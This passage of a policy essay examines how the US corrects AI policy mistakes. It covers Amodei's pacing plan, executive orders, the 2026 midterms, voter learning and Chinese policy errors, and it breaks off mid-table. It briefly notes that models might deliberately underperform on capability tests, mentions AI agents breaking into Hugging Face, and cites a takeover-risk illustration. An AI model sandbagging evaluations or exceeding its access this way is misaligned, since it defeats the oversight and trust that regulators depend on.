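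By this standard, the American policy changes since 2023 are evidence of revisability only.

The two German disputes ended differently. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their missiles of this type, and the American ones had left Germany by 1991. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but still has no permanent store for the most dangerous waste. The removal of the missiles seems to show that people can overestimate how irreversible a decision is, although opponents of the missiles mainly feared a nuclear war while they were there, which no treaty could have undone. Permission to train a dangerous AI model is similar, because a government can withdraw it at any time but may do so too late.

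### Inaction and vetoes

Delay can also do irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people who would otherwise have lived will die during any slowdown. Amodei has a personal reason to take this seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A country that slows down could also lose a lead it never regains.

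Since an irreversible step can still be justified, as Arrow and Fisher argued, supporters of this view have to compare the loss from delaying a step with the loss from taking it. This favours short delays over long ones. A three-month wait loses about three months of benefits, which is far less than the loss from permanently losing control over AI, but an indefinite ban puts no such limit on the benefits lost.

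Special rules can also give a minority a veto. If an irreversible step needed a two-thirds vote, just over a third of legislators could block it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. Someone would also have to decide which steps count as irreversible, and both sides would fight over the label. A waiting period mostly avoids a minority veto because it leaves the final decision with the majority. Britain's House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them.

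### Designs for slowing a decision

A government can slow irreversible steps in several ways, with different effects on correction time and volatility.

| Design | Effect on correction time | Effect on volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Statute in place of an executive order | Longer, for good and bad rules alike | Lower |
| Review period before release or further training | None directly, but testers can find a danger before the step | Little |
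| Trigger fixed in advance | Shorter, if tests detect the danger | Lower, because the argument comes before the emergency |
| Rule that is easier to tighten than to loosen | Shorter if the rule is too lax, longer if it is too strict | Lower |
| Expiry date | No longer than the rule's term, if legislators use the deadline to fix it | Higher, with a fight at each renewal |
| Independent agency | Shorter than for a statute, because the agency can rewrite its own rules | Lower, if a new president cannot replace its leaders |

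Mistakes in a statute are as hard to undo as its good provisions. Congress can reduce this problem by writing the basic duty into law and leaving the technical details to an agency. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, for instance, would probably have needed regular updates. California and New York already have laws on frontier models, which would serve as a backstop if Congress passes nothing.

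IFP wants the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and set fixed thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. People who disagree about the future could still agree on such a rule, since sceptics expect that companies will never reach the threshold. The rule's weak point is measurement, because companies might deliberately make their models underperform in tests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns of this in its proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, though it thinks auditors could probably detect it.

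A federal minimum standard that lets states be stricter, for example, is easier to tighten than to loosen, because any state could add protection but only Congress could lower the minimum. Section 3(c) of the June 2026 order, on compulsory licensing, is closer to a rule that is easier to loosen than to tighten.

Expiry dates suit emergency restrictions, which officials may otherwise leave in force out of habit. They suit permanent safety rules less well because the rules lapse if legislators do nothing. The federal ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Putting the expiry date on permission for a risky activity would be safer, because a company would then have to apply again before continuing.

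An independent agency needs discretion, which officials can abuse. The AI Futures Project compares two rules. Under one, every frontier company would have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. Under the other, assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap it. The group thinks the cap would work better if administered well, but that a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked. The rule on computing power would treat every frontier company alike, which is a strong argument for simple rules after the administration's disputes with Anthropic in 2026. An agency's independence also depends on whether the president can dismiss its leaders.

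### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei signed it. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total above 1,200 by the next day.

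The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but left open whether it would. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments must prepare early, because otherwise they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

IFP's researchers noted that the letter didn't specifically justify its claims, so they assessed the claims themselves. They found real evidence that companies are getting closer to fully automating AI research, which leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect by 2028. The dangers were harder to measure. It was also unclear how much automation had sped up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend, but tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare a brake and set conditions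 for its use before using it.

### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November Amodei published the most detailed plan of this kind from the head of a frontier company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation based on five principles:

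1. **Risk assessment:** companies assess every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or third parties they license, test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
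4. **A speed limit:** a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing:** an agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Trump's June order applies only before a model leaves the company. Amodei's rules would also cover models used only inside a company, as OpenAI was doing with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, observes that the second and fifth principles together nearly amount to a licence to train, which the government could withhold even without an imminent danger. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined process when they block a model, so that their decisions are not arbitrary or secret. The Commerce Department had no such process when it restricted his company's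 models in June.

The speed limit is the clearest example of slowing an irreversible step. If each model helps to build the next and every one must wait 90 days, a company can complete at most about four generations a year. A 60-day wait allows about six. The rule has little effect unless progress is fast. A 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to a generation that takes a year, but it makes a one-month generation take four times as long. Human researchers and older models could keep working during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

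A wait of 60 to 90 days may be long enough for researchers to find a mistake and for the White House to act on it. Outside researchers published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in about five weeks after OpenAI announced it, and the White House took about eight weeks to get from the announcement of Mythos Preview to a signed order. Both fit within 60 days, the second only narrowly. Congress is much slower. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that it had passed no new AI safety law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. A wait is therefore of little use unless an official already has the power to block the next step when it ends, which Amodei's second principle would provide.

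Anthropic has begun its own, shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors. Two weeks would not have been enough for either the researchers or the White House. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic can drop them at any time.

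### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Sacks wrote that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's requirements, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

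Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of those small models would be exempt. But Sacks has a point, because a challenger that caught up with the leaders would suddenly have to pay for audits, evaluators and risk assessments. It is more surprising that a leading company would want the speed limit. If the limit covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own version does, the leader must wait while a follower carries on. Exempting smaller models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these models, especially those that users can download and alter.

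In September Sacks had challenged the companies on different grounds, arguing that they do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Any single company can slow down without permission, but it may lose business to its rivals if it does so alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, and American antitrust law does restrict agreements between competitors.

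Anthropic's conduct partly supports Sacks. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) uses this kind of behaviour to argue for stricter regulation. He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly answers this criticism, since he now wants Congress to make the rules compulsory. His motives matter less than who writes the thresholds and whether outsiders can check how officials apply them.

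### Whether a wait spends the lead

A wait of 60 to 90 days is long compared with the American lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese companies kept working at full speed and each wait delayed American progress by its full length, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, and four would use up a year's. Amodei said in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct".

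Amodei's answer in that interview was much the same as Aschenbrenner's. He proposed using export controls to get two years ahead of China, then spending six months of that lead on making AI safe. Whatever its military value, the lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it to take more care.

Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would be the same share of a lead of eight to twelve months, which is near the top of Amodei's range. A second wait would bring the total above a quarter unless the United States had rebuilt its lead in between. This is a reason to reserve the wait for large jumps in capability, and it explains why Amodei combines the speed limit with tighter export controls. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats the cost of safety rules as a smaller concern, because the quality of a model depends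 mainly on computing power and the United States has much more of it.

A wait may also shrink the American lead by less than its full length. Anthropic says that Chinese companies stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project concludes that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. If half of China's progress depended on America's, a 90-day wait would shrink the lead by about 45 days. But Amodei's speed limit restricts only how a company uses a new model in its own research. The company could still sell access during the wait, and Chinese companies could distil the model while its American developer was forbidden to build on it.

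The AI Futures Project would tighten the limits if China adopts similar rules and relax them if China speeds up. As an illustration, it supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that safety rules could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead. Many experts would find these figures far too pessimistic. Even so, the example shows how much the race could limit caution, since few governments would knowingly accept a 40% risk if they had a safer choice.

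If both countries waited, neither would lose ground to the other, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying. IFP recommends that the United States start building the technology for this now, including a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what it is used for. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline could not confirm that either side was still waiting.

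## Whether American reversals follow evidence of error

A waiting period gives people time to find a mistake, but the government still has to act on what they find. Defenders of the self-correction argument can point to June 2026, when an administration that had promised to leave AI alone changed course after seeing what a new model could do. Sceptics answer that when two parties take turns in power, policy will reverse repeatedly even if nobody learns anything.

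American policy on foreign aid and abortion has alternated with the party holding the presidency. Ronald Reagan barred aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Bill Clinton lifted the ban, George W. Bush restored it, Barack Obama lifted it again, Donald Trump brought it back in a wider form, and Joe Biden ended it. The parties' disagreement about abortion is enough to explain every one of these changes, without any evidence that the previous policy was a mistake.

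Three tests help to tell a correction from a swing of this kind:

1. Someone had identified an error, with evidence, before the government changed the policy.
2. The change addresses that error.
3. The change lasts after the pressure for it fades.

A change can pass all three tests even if the officials behind it acted selfishly. Popper's case for elections assumes that politicians want to keep their jobs, and a politician who fixes a mistake only to win votes has still fixed it. Motives matter more for predicting the next decision. Officials who acted on evidence will probably do so again, but those who acted on a grudge may ignore the next warning if it concerns a company they like.

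### What usually gets an executive order revoked

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. With survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, she found that an order's chance of revocation depended on both the order itself and the political climate in later years.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated her analysis and extended it to 2021. About three-quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked. A change of party in the White House makes revocation more likely, but mainly for orders that need continued enforcement. Presidents are about 9 percentage points less likely to revoke an order that immediately moves, releases or reassigns government property or staff. Revoking such an order often achieves little, because the government can't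 easily reclaim land it has given away or make published information secret again.

Biden's AI order was the vulnerable kind, since it imposed continuing duties on companies and a president of the other party inherited it. Thrower also argued that orders signed while the other party holds part of Congress are safer because they tend to be more moderate. Republicans held the House when Biden signed his, but his successor still revoked it.

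None of these predictors measures whether a policy was working. The researchers did not set out to measure the role of evidence, so it may still have played a part. Their data also include some routine removal of outdated orders. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of them obsolete, and Thrower's main results are weaker without them. Still, a revocation soon after a change of party is to be expected with or without evidence of error, so its timing alone cannot prove that it corrected one.

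*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on changes to executive orders, finds that from 1955 to 2013 presidents were less likely to alter earlier orders when they faced an opposing Congress or high public disapproval. Trump had a friendly Congress in January 2025 and will have a hostile one from January 2027. If the pattern holds, he will then be less likely to change existing AI orders, including any that are mistaken.

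### Three decisions about AI

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in a directive that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, an unusually large number. According to *Between Two Fires*, Trump revoked 11 of Obama's orders when he took office in 2017, and Obama revoked nine of George W. Bush's in 2009.

Republicans had at least named an error beforehand. They complained in their 2024 platform that the order hindered innovation, but cited no evidence that reporting test results had slowed any developer. Trump does not seem to have waited for evidence either, since he revoked the order on 20 January and did not tell his advisers to find out which of the agencies' actions under it were causing problems until three days later.

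If the error was too much paperwork, the revocation fixed it completely. But it also ended the only requirement that companies give the federal government safety test results, which officials were trying to replace by June 2026. A defender could reply that voters had judged Biden's policies in November 2024 and that Trump carried out their verdict. But voters can hardly have been judging this policy, since AI affected almost nobody's vote in that election, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revocation looks much more like alternation between parties than correction of an error.

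Of the three cases, the June 2026 order best supports the self-correction argument. Mythos Preview provided the evidence first, and the same president then changed his own policy, so alternation between parties cannot explain the change. Some officials may also have considered the midterms, but the timing fits the model's announcement much better than the election calendar, and few voters would have noticed an order about classified tests.

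The order only partly addresses the error. Companies can decline to take part, and the tests cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. The order also does not apply to models a company uses only internally.

Whether the change will last is still unclear. By early December the order had been in force for six months, but new models kept appearing throughout that time, so the pressure behind it had continued. Trump has since called fears of AI a "hoax", but his Super Intelligence Force has taken the subject further than the order did. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the force used its first meeting in October to commission a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, and to ask Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to set up a way to report incidents.

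The Commerce Department's restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because people still disagree about whether there was an error to correct. If the flaw that Amazon's researchers reported gave users dangerous new abilities, releasing the model without conditions was a mistake, and the department noticed it within three days. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same things, the restriction was the mistake. People also dispute the motive for the restriction, because the administration had quarreled with Anthropic earlier.

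The letter was a poor remedy on either account, because it restricted only foreign nationals and a jailbreak works just as well for an American. If it made everyone safer, it did so only because Anthropic had to shut out all its users. The company's new classifier dealt with the flaw, though without the pressure Anthropic might have built it more slowly or not at all.

Ending the restriction was also a policy reversal, and it meets the criteria better than imposing it did. By then the government had test results on the new safeguards, and customers had experienced the effects of losing the service.

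| Decision | Error identified beforehand | Does the change address it? | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | A complaint about innovation, with little evidence | Yes, but at the cost of losing test results | Partly; the government later sought similar information |
| June 2026 order | Yes, from Mythos Preview | Partly; it is voluntary and limited to cyberattacks | So far, but the pressure has not faded |
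| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In dispute | Poorly; the flaw had nothing to do with nationality | No; it ended after 18 days |
| End of the licence requirement | Yes, from tests and the loss of service | Yes | So far |

These cases suggest that the United States corrects AI policy best when officials can see a specific danger or cost directly. Voters had little influence on any of them.

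### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats not yet counted for either party. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI politics newsletter Transformer, called it the party's best result since Watergate by some metrics.

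Some ballots addressed AI directly. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and that others, such as Granville and Piqua, banned them outright. Some of the votes in Illinois were only advisory.

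The ballot measures on data centres are weak evidence of how voters judge federal oversight of frontier AI. Residents worried about electricity and water supplies, noise and the loss of land. These concerns are reasonable, but they have little to do with whether a frontier model can build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A town that bans a data centre may also only move it to the next county.

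The races for Congress are harder to interpret. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Others give AI a larger role. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

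Polls seem to support both sides, mostly because the pollsters asked different things:

- Fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue when the New York Times and Siena let them give any answer, as Hashim and his colleagues reported before the election. The economy came first with 22%.
- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, also in October, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.
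- After the election the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI at the bottom of the list of what drove people's votes, with 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.
- In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports.

A voter can have one most important issue and several major ones, so the 1% and 56% figures can both be right. The larger figure probably overstates AI's influence, because people readily agree that a subject matters when asked about it by name. It also combines frontier AI with data centres, which affect electricity bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing happening with AI but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

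Some of the evidence for an AI backlash comes from which candidates lost. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from sceptic to booster, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats were boosters. This is evidence of a backlash only if boosters were rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats, and Newsweek does not give that comparison. Gage reports that all 11 candidates whom two anti-industry campaign groups tried to defeat lost, but in an election this lopsided, many of them would probably have lost anyway.

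But politicians act on what they believe about voters, and many evidently believe that voters care about AI. Hashim and his colleagues found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its guidance for almost half of the key battleground races. They also quote Brad Carson, who leads a network of AI safety campaign groups and argues that a small number of voters who care intensely can be enough to decide an election. Gun control and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet both have swung elections.

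### What voters want from AI rules

Voters seldom choose a candidate because of AI, but they do have opinions about it. In a Reuters poll published in October, most respondents wanted new regulations and said the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

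Public opinion is clearest about data centres built nearby. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of people in Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centres, favoured a temporary ban on building more.

Support for regulation is widespread, but few people vote on the issue, which gives politicians a lot of freedom. A member of Congress can ignore what most voters want on AI if they will re-elect him for other reasons, and a well-funded lobby can reward him for doing so. Congress behaved much like this before the election. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the vote was a fairly weak measure on the cost of electricity. Congress passed no law on frontier AI, although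 the Hugging Face break-in had been public for more than three months.

Congress did prevent what many voters would have considered a mistake. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, points out that the ban would have overridden California's and New York's frontier AI laws before they took effect. In Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, she calls the midterms a clear message in favour of such rules, though she has an obvious interest in reading them that way.

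### Bills for January 2027

Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when the new Congress sits in January. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), the proposals include protecting consumers from electricity costs linked to data centres, independent testing of advanced models, and clearer rules on when a company is liable for harm its products cause. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate majority, has named energy costs as a priority. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to oversee AI.

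The most detailed proposal on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in the summer with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. She is now strengthening it. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, as Amodei also wants, and make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order a developer to fix specific problems, or pause its models if the developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. Such a law would do better on the tests than anything in the table, because it responds to things that have already gone wrong, it covers models before their release, and a later president could not revoke it alone.

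Passing it would be harder, because with 55 seats the Democrats would need at least five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By WilmerHale's count, that means at least 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House, even if no Democrat defects.

Some Democrats may well defect. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because many different types of Democrats won and they agree on little about AI. Party members had put forward competing plans before the election (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

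Hashim nevertheless suspects that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him on AI. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, described any AI legislation as unlikely to pass while Trump is president. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks the chances are better than people expect, since Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, and a crisis could overcome the president's opposition.

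The threat of Trump's veto could also shape a bill, even if he never uses it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this because a bill that has to satisfy the president is more likely to be light-touch. People who think frontier AI needs strict rules will see the compromise as a failure to correct an error.

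Control of Congress lets Democrats expose more even without a new law. Committee chairs can demand documents and make witnesses testify under oath, and they don't need the president's signature to do so. WilmerHale expects them to ask how the Commerce Department approved chip sales to China, and whether the government's AI testers have kept their capacity and independence.

### Whether voters punish the right mistakes

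Elections improve policy only if voters reward and punish politicians for the right things. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether they do, using data on disaster damage, federal spending and the vote for the president's party in nearly every American county. The data covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so the results depend on how spending and votes changed within each county.

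Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over time. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

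Voters may fail to reward disaster preparation because they reward only money paid directly to them. Healy and Malhotra found more support for this explanation than for impatience. Relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, won no votes either, and voters failed to reward even preparation projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not tell how many voters had heard about the preparations.

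Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about disaster relief. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support for prevention remained stronger than support for relief after respondents had read arguments on both sides. Ballot measures to prevent disasters passed as often as other ballot measures.

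Both studies may be right, because it is easier for voters to favour prevention in a survey than to notice it in an election. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention if they knew about it, but that they mostly hear about relief, which follows a newsworthy disaster. Politicians may also misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, notes that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster.

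The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish whoever is in office for their pain, even when no politician could have prevented it. They call this blind retrospection. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November as a result. They also found that presidents lose votes because of droughts and floods. If they are right, voters may remove a government that handled AI well, or keep one that handled it badly, because of luck.

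In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall checked the shark result against every fatal shark attack in American history and county results in presidential elections from 1872 to 2012. They found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also shrank when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels defended their findings in a reply.

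Severe weather may be a better test than shark attacks because it affects far more voters. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather, but respond much more strongly to what those officials do about it. When a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. Voters in these studies therefore do take officials' conduct into account, though they mostly notice what happens after the disaster.

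### Why a quiet term proves so little

Even perfectly rational voters would have little reason to reward a policy because a disaster didn't happen. Suppose a safety rule halves the yearly chance of a serious AI accident, from 10% to 5%, but a voter starts out thinking it equally likely that the rule does this and that it does nothing. The chance of a four-year presidential term without an accident is about 81% if the rule works and 66% if it doesn't. After a term without an accident, the voter's confidence that the rule works should rise only from 50% to about 55%.

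An accident would change the voter's confidence more, but in the wrong direction, since the rule in this case works. The chance of an accident over the term is about 19% if the rule works and 34% if it doesn't, so after an accident the voter's confidence in the rule should fall to about 35%. A president who introduced a good rule would gain little from success and could lose a good deal through bad luck. Meanwhile, companies would complain about the delays.

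The year 2000 bug raised a similar problem. Programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and very little broke on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while many of the programmers thought they had averted it.

The officials behind the June 2026 order therefore had little hope of winning votes with it. Their decision suggests that experts inside the government can prompt a correction without waiting for voters. Voters are likely to play a larger part after a visible failure such as the Hugging Face break-in.

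The voters in the example learned so little because accidents are rare. They would learn more from near misses, which are much more common. If an effective rule cut near misses from 40 a year to 20, one year's figures would give voters better evidence than several terms without an accident, provided that companies reported honestly. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would make companies report near misses to the government, but voters could use the figures only if officials published them. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the government's own testers to pause their public reports.

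## Whether China corrects its mistakes less well

The United States corrects its mistakes unevenly, but the argument for an American lead only requires it to do better than China. Sen and Harari both argued that autocracies are poor at correcting mistakes, and China's history includes some terrible examples. It also includes mistaken policies that the government dropped within months. The cases differ in how long the error lasted, how much harm it did, what ended it, and whether anyone in China could call it an error in public.

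### Four Chinese mistakes

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise the countryside through giant communes. Local officials competed to report impossible harvests, and the state took grain according to those reports. By the spring of 1959 the leadership had begun to rein in the campaign. At a party meeting in Lushan that July, defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised it in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a purge of "right opportunists", and officials went back to exaggerating. The official death rate rose from 12 per thousand people in 1958 to 25 in 1960, so most of the deaths came after a senior leader had identified the mistake.

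*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. It finds that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect. The state had fixed its grain quotas in advance, taking a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust them when harvests fell short. It finally cut the quotas and closed the communal kitchens in 1961.

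The one-child policy lasted far longer. The party announced it in 1980 and replaced it with a two-child limit in January 2016. Women had averaged nearly six children in 1970 and fewer than three by 1980, so most of the fall in births came before the policy. Doctors performed over 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone, many of them forced. By the early 1990s the birth rate was too low to keep the population stable, but the government kept the limit for more than twenty years after that. From the early 2000s, demographers could petition for a change if they kept to technical arguments. Three of them, Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu, predicted in *Population, Policy, and Politics* (2013) that history would judge the policy more harshly than the famine, because leaders had corrected the mistakes behind the famine fairly quickly, while the policy's damage to families would last.

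India's government, by comparison, sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, often under duress, while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties. She called an election, lost it badly in March 1977, and the coercion stopped. But more than 30 American states passed compulsory sterilisation laws, under which doctors sterilised about 60,000 people between 1907 and the 1970s. Elections did little for the victims, who were mostly poor or in institutions.

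China's zero-COVID policy of lockdowns and mass testing saved many lives in 2020 and 2021. It became much harder to defend once the highly infectious Omicron variant arrived in early 2022. In May, after Shanghai had spent weeks in lockdown, the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable, and Chinese censors deleted his remarks. The government eased some rules on 11 November. Later that month a fire killed ten people in Urumqi. Many residents there blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths, and protests spread to several cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining restrictions.

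China ended its zero-COVID policy late and without preparing for the change. Many people over 80 had received no booster, and the government had never approved the most effective foreign vaccines for general use. In *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the two months after the policy ended.

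In *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego, why nobody had got China to abandon zero-COVID sooner. Shih blamed the party's determination to keep its power, even where giving some up would not threaten its survival. In his view, leaders would rather do without a better health policy if it meant more independent scientists, an attitude he summed up as "Some people die, whatever." He did not blame a lack of expert advice, which he thought had plenty of ways to reach the top.

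The crackdown on technology companies began in November 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, ten days after he criticised them in a speech. Regulators then fined his other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, and banned profit-making tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. In March 2022 Vice Premier Liu He promised more predictable regulation, and the campaign gradually eased.

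| Policy | How long the error lasted | Cost | What ended it | Could people call it an error publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | About 3 years | 16.5 to 45 million deaths | A famine too large for leaders to deny | No; Peng lost his post over a private letter |
| One-child policy | 35 years, over 20 of them with very low birth rates | Forced sterilisations and an ageing population | Fear of a shrinking workforce | Partly, from the early 2000s |
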